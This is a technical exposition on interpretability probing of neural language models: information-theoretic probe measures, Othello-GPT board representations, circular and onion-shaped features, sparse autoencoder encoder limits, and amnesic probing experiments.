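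A true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is a function of R. The negative estimates mean that even the best of 50 probes, trained on a whole treebank, failed to extract from BERT's activations information that a word vector provided directly. The measured gains therefore depend partly on ease of extraction, which the definition was meant to exclude. Perfect probes would remove this dependence, but the gain would then be how much information the sentence adds to the word for tagging, which is again a fact about language.

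Zhu and Rudzicz use the formula for the log loss to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. A low loss can come from high mutual information or from a small KL term, and a small KL term means that the probe has learned the task. They found nearly identical errors for control tasks and control functions. Up to a constant, each error is the real probe's KL term minus the control probe's. But to show that the two errors are interchangeable, they assume that the control function leaves nothing in the activations that helps predict the label. The control functions above were designed to preserve the word, which helps a great deal in predicting the label.

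Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes in more than 10,000 configurations and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Zhu and Rudzicz call these correlations high because they are similar to those between the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion (0.06 to 0.18). But all of these correlations are weak, so the two criteria probably won't pick the same probe.

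### Usable information

Selectivity and gain can therefore favour different probes, and neither builds the probe's limits into the quantity it measures. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by replacing the all-powerful observer with one who can use only functions from a chosen family V. Each function f takes an activation, or nothing, and returns a probability for every label. The definitions are

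- H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[r](y) that any f in V achieves with the activation
- H_V(Y) = the lowest average that any f in V achieves without it
- I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

V-information measures how much seeing an activation helps a family of probes, V, predict a property. The family must let a probe ignore the activation, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information.

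Take the two-bit activation (a, b) again, with fair and independent bits, and let Y be a XOR b. Without the activation, the best prediction is 50–50, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score s = ua + vb + c and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its loss is log₂(1 + eˢ) when the label is 0 and log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when the label is 1. Whatever the weights,

s(0,0) + s(1,1) − s(1,0) − s(0,1) = 0

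The average loss is the average of log₂(1 + eᶻ) at four points z whose mean is zero. This function curves upwards, so the average loss is at least the function's value at zero, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Linear probes therefore have 0 bits of V-information about XOR.

This happens even though the best linear classifier gets three of the four inputs right. If it puts three inputs on the correct side with a score of size s, the fourth lands on the wrong side with a score of size 3s. That confident mistake raises the log loss by more than the three correct answers lower it.

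A probe with two hidden ReLU neurons computes XOR exactly, and increasing its output weights brings its loss as close to zero as we like, so it can use 1 bit of information. One layer later, the XOR network has computed XOR itself, so linear probes can use 1 bit too. Linear probes can still use 0 bits at that layer of the copying network.

Processing has raised the usable information from 0 bits to 1, an increase that the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. The inequality relies on an observer who can compute f(t(R)) from R for any processing step t and any function f. A linear observer can't do this when t contains a ReLU, because f(t(R)) is no longer linear in R. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the decrypted one does but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They differ only in wording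 from *Data Checklist* (2024), since they describe the inequality as violated and it describes the inequality as intact because processing only makes existing information more usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the same idea into a measure of the structure that a computationally limited observer can learn from data.

**Conditional probing.** Suppose that an activation encodes a word's part of speech only where the word alone leaves it ambiguous. A probe on this activation would do worse than a probe on plain word vectors, since most words are unambiguous, and subtracting the two scores would give a negative result. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B joined to the activation, the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros, and the difference in log loss estimates

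I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Conditional probing can also credit an activation with information that a linear probe can extract only by combining the activation with the baseline. Suppose the baseline B is two bits, a and b, and the activation R is their AND. A linear probe for XOR gets no information from B alone and 0.31 bits from R alone, but it gets the full 1 bit from both together, because XOR = a + b − 2·AND. Conditional probing therefore credits R with 1 bit, while subtracting B's score from R's gives 0.31 bits.

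Linear probes on ELMo, with its word-vector layer as the baseline, give 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second under plain subtraction. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so much of the first layer's advantage came from word identity, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. For dependency labels, the first layer keeps a clear lead (1.00 bits against 0.87). In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, the part-of-speech information that word vectors lack persists into much deeper layers than the overall figures suggest.

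**The Bayesian version.** V-information assumes that the observer has found the best function in V, however many examples that takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead consider an observer who starts with a prior over the probe's weights and updates it on N labelled examples, d_N. Bayesian mutual information is the drop in this observer's expected log loss from seeing the activation:

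I_θ(R → Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | R, d_N)

Both terms are averages over the true distribution, so confidence in mistaken beliefs does not increase the quantity. With suitable priors, the quantity is zero before the observer sees any data. As N grows, it approaches mutual information if the family contains the true distribution, and V-information otherwise. The data-processing inequality fails here for a different reason. Even if the family contains all the functions needed, the observer may not have learned them yet, and processing can reduce the number of examples required to learn them.

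Bayesian information can also be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell plotted it against the number of examples, N, for English dependency labels. With few examples, probes predicted worse from the activations of BERT and its relatives than from no activation at all, because they overfitted the activations' many dimensions. FastText vectors did not have this problem. Random word vectors needed much more data to yield information about parts of speech, but in English they nearly caught up with fastText given enough examples, as the theory predicts, since both identify the word. The experiments used a single best-fitting set of weights rather than a full Bayesian average, so the curves are essentially those of ordinary regularised probes.

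### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to learn labels from activations. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps her compress the labels, but Bob also needs the probe to decode them.

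In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure, and divide the n labels into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. She sends the first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. With K possible labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1

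where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. For a made-up example, take 16 labels of four kinds, with blocks that end at 4, 8 and 16. The table gives the probability of each correct label and the resulting cost.

| Labels | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, no probe | 1/4 each: 8 bits | 1/4 each: 8 bits |
| 5–8, probe trained on 4 | 1/2 each: 4 bits | 1/4 each: 8 bits |
| 9–16, probe trained on 8 | 0.9 each: 1.2 bits | 1/2 each: 8 bits |
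| Total | 13.2 bits | 24 bits |

Suppose that after training on all 16 labels, both probes give every correct label a probability of 0.9. Encoding the labels with either trained probe would then take 2.4 bits, so the probes look equally good. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the codelength, 10.8 bits for the real task and 21.6 for the control, as the bits needed to describe the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this interpretation by proving that the remainder is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. That length is relative to the weights the training algorithm tends to produce, so a different algorithm can give a different length.

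Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges for the weights directly. Its length is the expected log loss plus the KL divergence between a distribution over weights and a prior fixed in advance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that variational codes are often much longer than online ones, but on these tasks the two were similar. Here are the online results for tagging and its control task on ELMo, with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

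| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted random tags (the control task) more accurately than real ones, but encoding the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight, while codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten. The variational code also removes neurons the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units feeding the last two weight matrices for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the control.

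Voita and Titov then replaced the layers above ELMo's trained word vectors with random ones. The table shows online codelengths in kilobits.

| Task | Word vectors only | Random first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 1149 | 1081 | 570 |
| Dependency labels | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 |
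| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

Trained layers outperform random ones on every task, but how much of the result is due to training is less clear. Voita and Titov say that the benefit of context is at least twice as large in the trained network, which is true when the benefit is measured by the compression ratio (the length without any probe divided by the codelength). In bits saved, the random layer achieves 168 of the trained layer's 270 kilobits on part of speech, or 62%, but only about a tenth of the trained layer's saving on constituents and semantic roles. Randomly mixing neighbouring words evidently helps a great deal with some properties and very little with others.

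Pimentel and Cotterell object that codelength grows without limit as the dataset grows, so a figure in kilobits means little by itself. This objection doesn't affect comparisons on the same dataset, such as those above. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online code has no explicit penalty for complexity and that its length depends on the learning algorithm. That dependence is harder to avoid than the dependence on dataset size.

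### Accuracy against complexity

Codelength adds fit and complexity together with fixed weights. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) keep the two separate by training many probes on each representation and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the curve of optimal probes (the hypervolume) summarises the representation.

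A linear probe's complexity can be measured by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. A multilayer probe's complexity can be measured by shuffling the labels, training the probe on them, and recording its accuracy on that same training data. This measures only memorisation, because the probe sees no new sentences and different occurrences of a word get unrelated labels, whereas a control task gives them all the same label.

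On part-of-speech tagging the results were embarrassing for BERT. Under the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat it at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. A simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, and a one-hot vector makes that as easy as possible to read. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging is too easy a task, and move to full dependency parsing, where the probe must find every word's grammatical parent. The hypervolumes there, with shuffled labels as the complexity measure, were:

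| Language | Random word vectors | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

BERT is clearly ahead in Basque, English and Finnish, slightly ahead in Turkish, and behind fastText in Marathi. Pimentel and Cotterell later rejected the call for harder tasks. They argued that tagging is hard enough if the probe gets few examples, and that the complexity measure caused the flat curves.

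A probe's measured complexity can change for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. If we multiply every activation by ten, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, and its nuclear norm falls tenfold. *Pareto Probing* itself warns that one can always choose a prior over weights to favour certain probes.

### What could justify the choice

These measures can rank the same layers differently. For parts of speech in ELMo, selectivity favours the second layer, while codelength favours the first by a wide margin and conditional V-information favours the first by 0.02 bits or less. None of the measures is wrong, but each depends on a choice of family, prior or training procedure that the data do not determine. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues call the family V a hypothesis about how structure is encoded, and they deliberately make no claim about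 which family is correct.

In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) argue that the choice should follow from the research goal. For someone who plans to train a classifier on the activations, the number of examples it needs matters, and the online code measures something close to that. The online code is a less natural measure of what information the network itself can use, because the later layers learned from their own training objective, on far more text, and never had to learn from the probe's labels.

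When the question is what the network itself can read from its activations, the best available argument for choosing a probe comes from *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that a probe should have exactly the form of the component that receives the activations. This justifies linear probes at the last layer, where a linear map turns activations into scores for the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studies how much information survives that map. Attention heads call for a different probe. A head compares pairs of words using two matrices, so Pimentel and colleagues trained new matrices of the same size to predict a sentence's whole syntax tree. They estimate that English sentences contain 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT and far less from an untrained copy. An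 earlier kind of probe, which forces the two matrices to be equal, extracted at most 23 bits, so it would have understated what a head could read.

None of BERT's learned attention heads computed weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The heads may compute the trees jointly, or they may not use them at all. Matching a probe's architecture to a component's therefore justifies only a claim about what the component could extract.

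The stronger claim, that the network does read its activations in the way V specifies, needs evidence from the parts of the network that read them. In the two-bit example, the copying network's weights are enough, because they show that nothing downstream reads b. In a large network, the claim has to be tested through a prediction. If later layers use the property through a particular function of the activations, then altering the activations to change that function's value should change the output accordingly.

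## Structure that simple tools miss

Control tasks and random-weight baselines catch probes that find too much, but not probes that are too simple to find structure that is there. In the two-bit example, a researcher who trusted only linear probes would report no usable information about XOR, even in the network whose output is XOR. Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

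### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to predict a legal next move from the moves so far. The network was given only the names of the squares played, not the rules or the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and so without a quarter of all games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

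Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates, in percent, across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, because 47% of the squares are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or 23.5% of the time. The linear probe's error on the trained networks is close to 23.5%, so it probably learned which squares were occupied and very little about the colours. Someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the network doesn't keep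 track of the colours.

On the random network, the more expressive probe did hardly better than the linear probe. This is good evidence that it didn't compute the board itself from the list of moves when applied to the trained network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training could have put the moves into a form that makes the board easier to compute.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Li and colleagues picked a square and edited the activation x by gradient descent, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's loss when the target is the same board with only that square changed. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards because later layers would otherwise still receive information about the old board. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted the false positives and false negatives. The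 edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the edit can't simply have replaced one legal game with another.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was non-linear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network and changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it was the opponent's. At the best layer, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate with these labels but only 75.0% with black and white labels. The non-linear probe had reached 98.7% with black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the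 same figures for the new labels, rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5%.

The relabelling works because a disc's colour is the XOR of two facts. The disc is black when it is "mine" or white is the current player, but not both. If the activations encode those facts along separate directions, as in the two-bit example, the first paper's non-linear probe presumably computed the XOR itself. The paper was right that the activations determine the colours, but some of the non-linearity belonged to the probe.

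Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. After flipping a disc, this left 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. After removing a disc, it left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. However, neither intervention shows whether the network uses the labels "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". The current player doesn't change within a single position, so turning a white disc black is the same edit as turning "yours" into "mine" (or the reverse). Better evidence for the relative labels comes from the attention heads, some of which attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

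The random-weight baseline in the second paper is less helpful. It puts a linear probe's accuracy on a random network at about 35%, which is worse than always answering "empty", whereas Li and colleagues' linear probe got more than 70% on their random network. It is therefore unclear how much of the 99.6% a linear probe could reach on a random network with the new labels.

The episode means that a claim of accessibility has to name the variable as well as the family of functions. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. Suppose a neuron represents the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. An expressive probe is less sensitive to this choice, so it is useful for discovering that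 there is something to explain. In this episode, the linear probe was better at showing what the network represented, but only after somebody had guessed the variable.

Even the right variable doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. It may use simpler methods when the board is nearly full, although editing its internal representation of the board still changes its moves at that stage. The basic finding has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

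### Weekdays on a circle

Relabelling reduced Othello-GPT's board to single directions, but some concepts seem to need at least two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent (as latitude and longitude might be) or never active together (as with different dog breeds). To find irreducible features, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions, since an SAE tends to spread such a feature over many latents. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group held the days of the week in order around a circle, and another held the months.

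They tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They fitted a linear map from the activation's five largest principal components to a circle, with day α at the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They then moved the activation to a different day's point and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions, so having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

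Engels and colleagues compared the supervised circle with one from the SAE, which was trained without weekday labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, where both circles were fitted, intervening on the SAE's circle was slightly less effective than intervening on the supervised one. When they applied the same two circles at layer 6, the SAE's still worked, but the supervised one had almost no effect. They take this as tentative evidence that the SAE had found something closer to the network's own feature.

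A linear probe with two outputs can find the circle of weekdays, so Engels and colleagues describe it as multi-dimensional rather than non-linear in the stricter sense. A tool that looks for one direction per concept would miss it. For example, if Monday is day zero, the cosine alone has the same value for Sunday and Tuesday.

Two papers from 2026 narrow what the circle explains. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February, rather than by moving around the circle of months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered with the month for 14 about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout, but at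 the position where the model produces its answer, it doesn't appear until layers 22 to 25, after the addition at layer 18.

Engels and colleagues' intervention therefore showed that models read the month from the plane, but not that they calculate with the circle's geometry. Llama instead calculates with other circles, whose periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers. Probes trained on ordinary addition found these circles. Editing along them changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, but only when Feucht and colleagues scaled the edit up tenfold.

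The other paper, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), concerns the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and inferred that the circle represents time as continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

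Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the ring at layer 2, and the model's output changed in seven steps rather than smoothly. Some of this stepping comes from the scores of the weekday names themselves, but a weaker version remained without them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, the arcs between the days came from the tool, because researchers fitted a curve through seven points. Weekdays are unusually discrete, though, and the same test might give a different result for a concept like colour.

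### Onions

In the circle, direction identifies the day. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that depends on size. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens.

A one-dimensional version shows how the code works. Let there be two tokens, +1 and −1, and multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16. The sequence +, −, + becomes

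h = 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76

The largest term decides the sign of h, so a positive h means the first token was +. Subtracting 1 from 0.76 leaves −0.24, so the second token was −. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third was +. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion because each layer has to come off before the next is readable. No single threshold on h identifies the second token, since it is + at 1.56 and −0.44 but − at 0.76 and −1.24.

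They tested three hypotheses by editing a stored sequence and checking whether the network then output the intended one. Under the first hypothesis, each position has its own linear subspace, and under the second, each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. To test the third, they used the onion intervention, which adds the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position. The table shows the percentage of successful edits by the size of the network's vector.

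| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The smallest networks could reproduce at least 95% of sequences, yet both linear hypotheses failed on them completely. At size 64, a linear probe decoded 1% of sequences and a multilayer probe 4%, while a probe that repeatedly decoded the largest term and subtracted it decoded 97%. Adding a hidden layer makes a probe more expressive in general, but it helped little here without the right decoding procedure.

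The onion tools also work on networks without onions. Networks that don't receive their own previous output while reciting can't peel off layers, and at size 64 a linear probe decodes 89% of their sequences. The onion probe still got 96% on them, so a high score doesn't show which code a network uses. The intervention is more informative at this size, since it succeeds 87% of the time on the onion networks and 41% on the others. On the largest networks it succeeds with both kinds, even though the evidence there favours linear subspaces.

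*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists circles and onions as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as linear directions. The onion is the clearer counterexample, because the circle still lies in its own plane. But Csordás and colleagues found onions only in small recurrent networks, on a task that always requires recalling tokens in order, and they did not test whether transformers learn them.

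The usual linear tool for syntax is the structural probe, the equal-matrix probe that extracted fewer bits about BERT's sentence trees than an attention-shaped one. White and colleagues (2021) developed a non-linear version. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite that work as evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. They also prove that unrestricted non-linear maps can match almost any network to any algorithm, so a better fit alone is weak evidence about how a network encodes a concept.

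### When an SAE's encoder is too weak

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a version of the same problem. Given a trained dictionary D, the best code for an activation x is the c that minimises ‖x − Dc‖² + α‖c‖₁. Finding it generally takes an iterative search. An SAE instead learns an encoder, usually one linear map followed by a threshold, and applies it to every activation. This is called amortised inference because training one encoder replaces a separate search for each input. The amortisation gap is the average loss of the encoder's codes minus that of the best codes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return a best code every time.

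Three directions in a plane are enough to create structure that a simple encoder misses. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), which add up to zero, and suppose that at most two of them are present at once, in any positive amounts. Each activation x can then be written as such a combination in exactly one way. The encoder computes the amount of d₁ as ReLU(m · x + b).

- When d₁ and d₂ are present, this is correct for all amounts only if m · d₁ = 1, m · d₂ = 0 and b = 0.
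- When d₁ and d₃ are present, it also requires m · d₃ = 0.

Adding these up gives m · (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = 1, which is impossible because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. More training can't fix this, but a slightly stronger encoder can, by computing ⅔dᵢ · x for each direction and subtracting the smallest of the three results from all three. For x = d₁ + d₂, the results are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, and subtracting −2/3 from each gives the correct code (1, 1, 0). For the same x, an ordinary encoder that uses ReLU(dᵢ · x) returns (1/2, 1/2, 0).

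In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) prove that an SAE whose encoder is a linear map with a simple non-linearity must have an amortisation gap, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that the true code is recoverable. Shi and colleagues describe how much a stronger method, sparse optimisation, can gain in theory. For a single linear map to read back every combination of active features, the activation's width has to grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimisation needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the feature directions are suitably arranged. The bound for linear maps doesn't apply directly to the usual SAE encoder, which also has a threshold.

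A smaller gap means better codes for a given dictionary, but not necessarily a better account of the network. In the three-latent SAE for the copying network, the encoder was already exact, yet the dictionary contained pieces of XOR that the network never used. Optimising the codes further would not have removed those pieces from the dictionary.

The argument for simple probes also favours a weak encoder, since each of its latents computes no more than a single neuron in the next MLP block could. But it doesn't justify limiting the encoder to one step, because the correction in the three-direction example takes only a little more non-linear computation, and a network with several layers left could perform it. A stronger encoder has found something about the network if its codes better predict the effects of interventions. In the example, one could change the amount of d₁ from 1 to 2 and see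 whether later layers respond to the amounts in the exact code or to the halved ones from the ordinary encoder.

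## Causal tests and their dependence on the tool's expressivity

Intervening on a network's activations can show whether the network uses a property, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. But most intervention tools are themselves trained, and a sufficiently expressive one can produce the effect it is supposed to detect.

### Properties that a task does not require

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested whether a probe can find properties that a network doesn't need for its task. The researchers trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One group of networks saw only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help with the task. Another group saw an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The researchers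 then used a probe with one hidden layer to predict the tense of new sentences from each network's activations. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, where guessing gets 50.

| How the network combines words | Pretrained word vectors, mixed tenses | Pretrained word vectors, past only | Word vectors from scratch, mixed tenses | Word vectors from scratch, past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
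| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| Recurrent, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

The networks that could not have used tense encoded it about as well as the others. The probe could not have relied on memorised verbs, because its training and test sentences had different main verbs. Most of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, and the networks passed it along. But the probe still scored more than ten points above chance when the word vectors were learned from scratch.

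In an even simpler case from the same paper, networks had to decide whether two strings start with the same letter, and half of the strings had a "c" inserted at a random later position. The c's were irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect them well above chance. Networks with smaller activation vectors did the task equally well but kept less information about the c's. Incidental information therefore seems to survive partly because the vectors have room for it.

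### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing that property from the activations should make its output worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions the classifier relies on. For a single direction w of length one, this replaces each activation x with x − (w · x)w.
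3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always giving the most common label.
4. Feed the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure the change in its output.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts a word. A linear probe could find the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from always giving the most common label. But removing this information left BERT's word predictions about as accurate as before (94.2%, against 94.0% before removal). Removing information about named entities lowered accuracy to 83.1%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

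Accuracy was high in that experiment because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. It was therefore slightly too strong to call phrase boundaries "unused".

The main objection is that the procedure can remove much more than its target. For dependency labels, it deleted up to 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Elazar and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions. With the words hidden, accuracy was 4.67% whether they deleted dependency information or random directions, so by their own rule there was no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels in that setting. In the second, they gave the correct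 label back and retrained the output layer. With the words visible, this restored accuracy to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only 73.8% for dependency labels, so the dependency deletion had removed something else as well. Even this control is lenient, because adding labels and retraining improves accuracy by three to four points when nothing has been removed.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that delete fewer directions. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent with the words visible. Each "random" row shows the accuracy after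 deleting as many random directions as the method above it deletes.

| Removal method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Repeated classifiers, original | 7.1 | 12.3 | 61.9 |
| Random | 12.3 | 56.5 | 89.7 |
| Repeated classifiers, rerun | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
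| Random | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

In the rerun, random deletion did more damage than the original method for two of the three properties. The gentler methods always did more damage than random deletion, so the conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the effects are much smaller. For coarse parts of speech, the loss was 32 points in the original experiment, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The loss also fell where one would expect. With mean projection, accuracy on determiners such as "the" dropped by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs didn't change.

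All three methods remove only what linear functions can find, so they can also miss a property that the network uses. In the two-bit example, the average activation is (½, ½) both when a XOR b is 0 and when it is 1, so mean projection has no direction to delete. The test would show no effect in the XOR network, even though that network outputs a XOR b.

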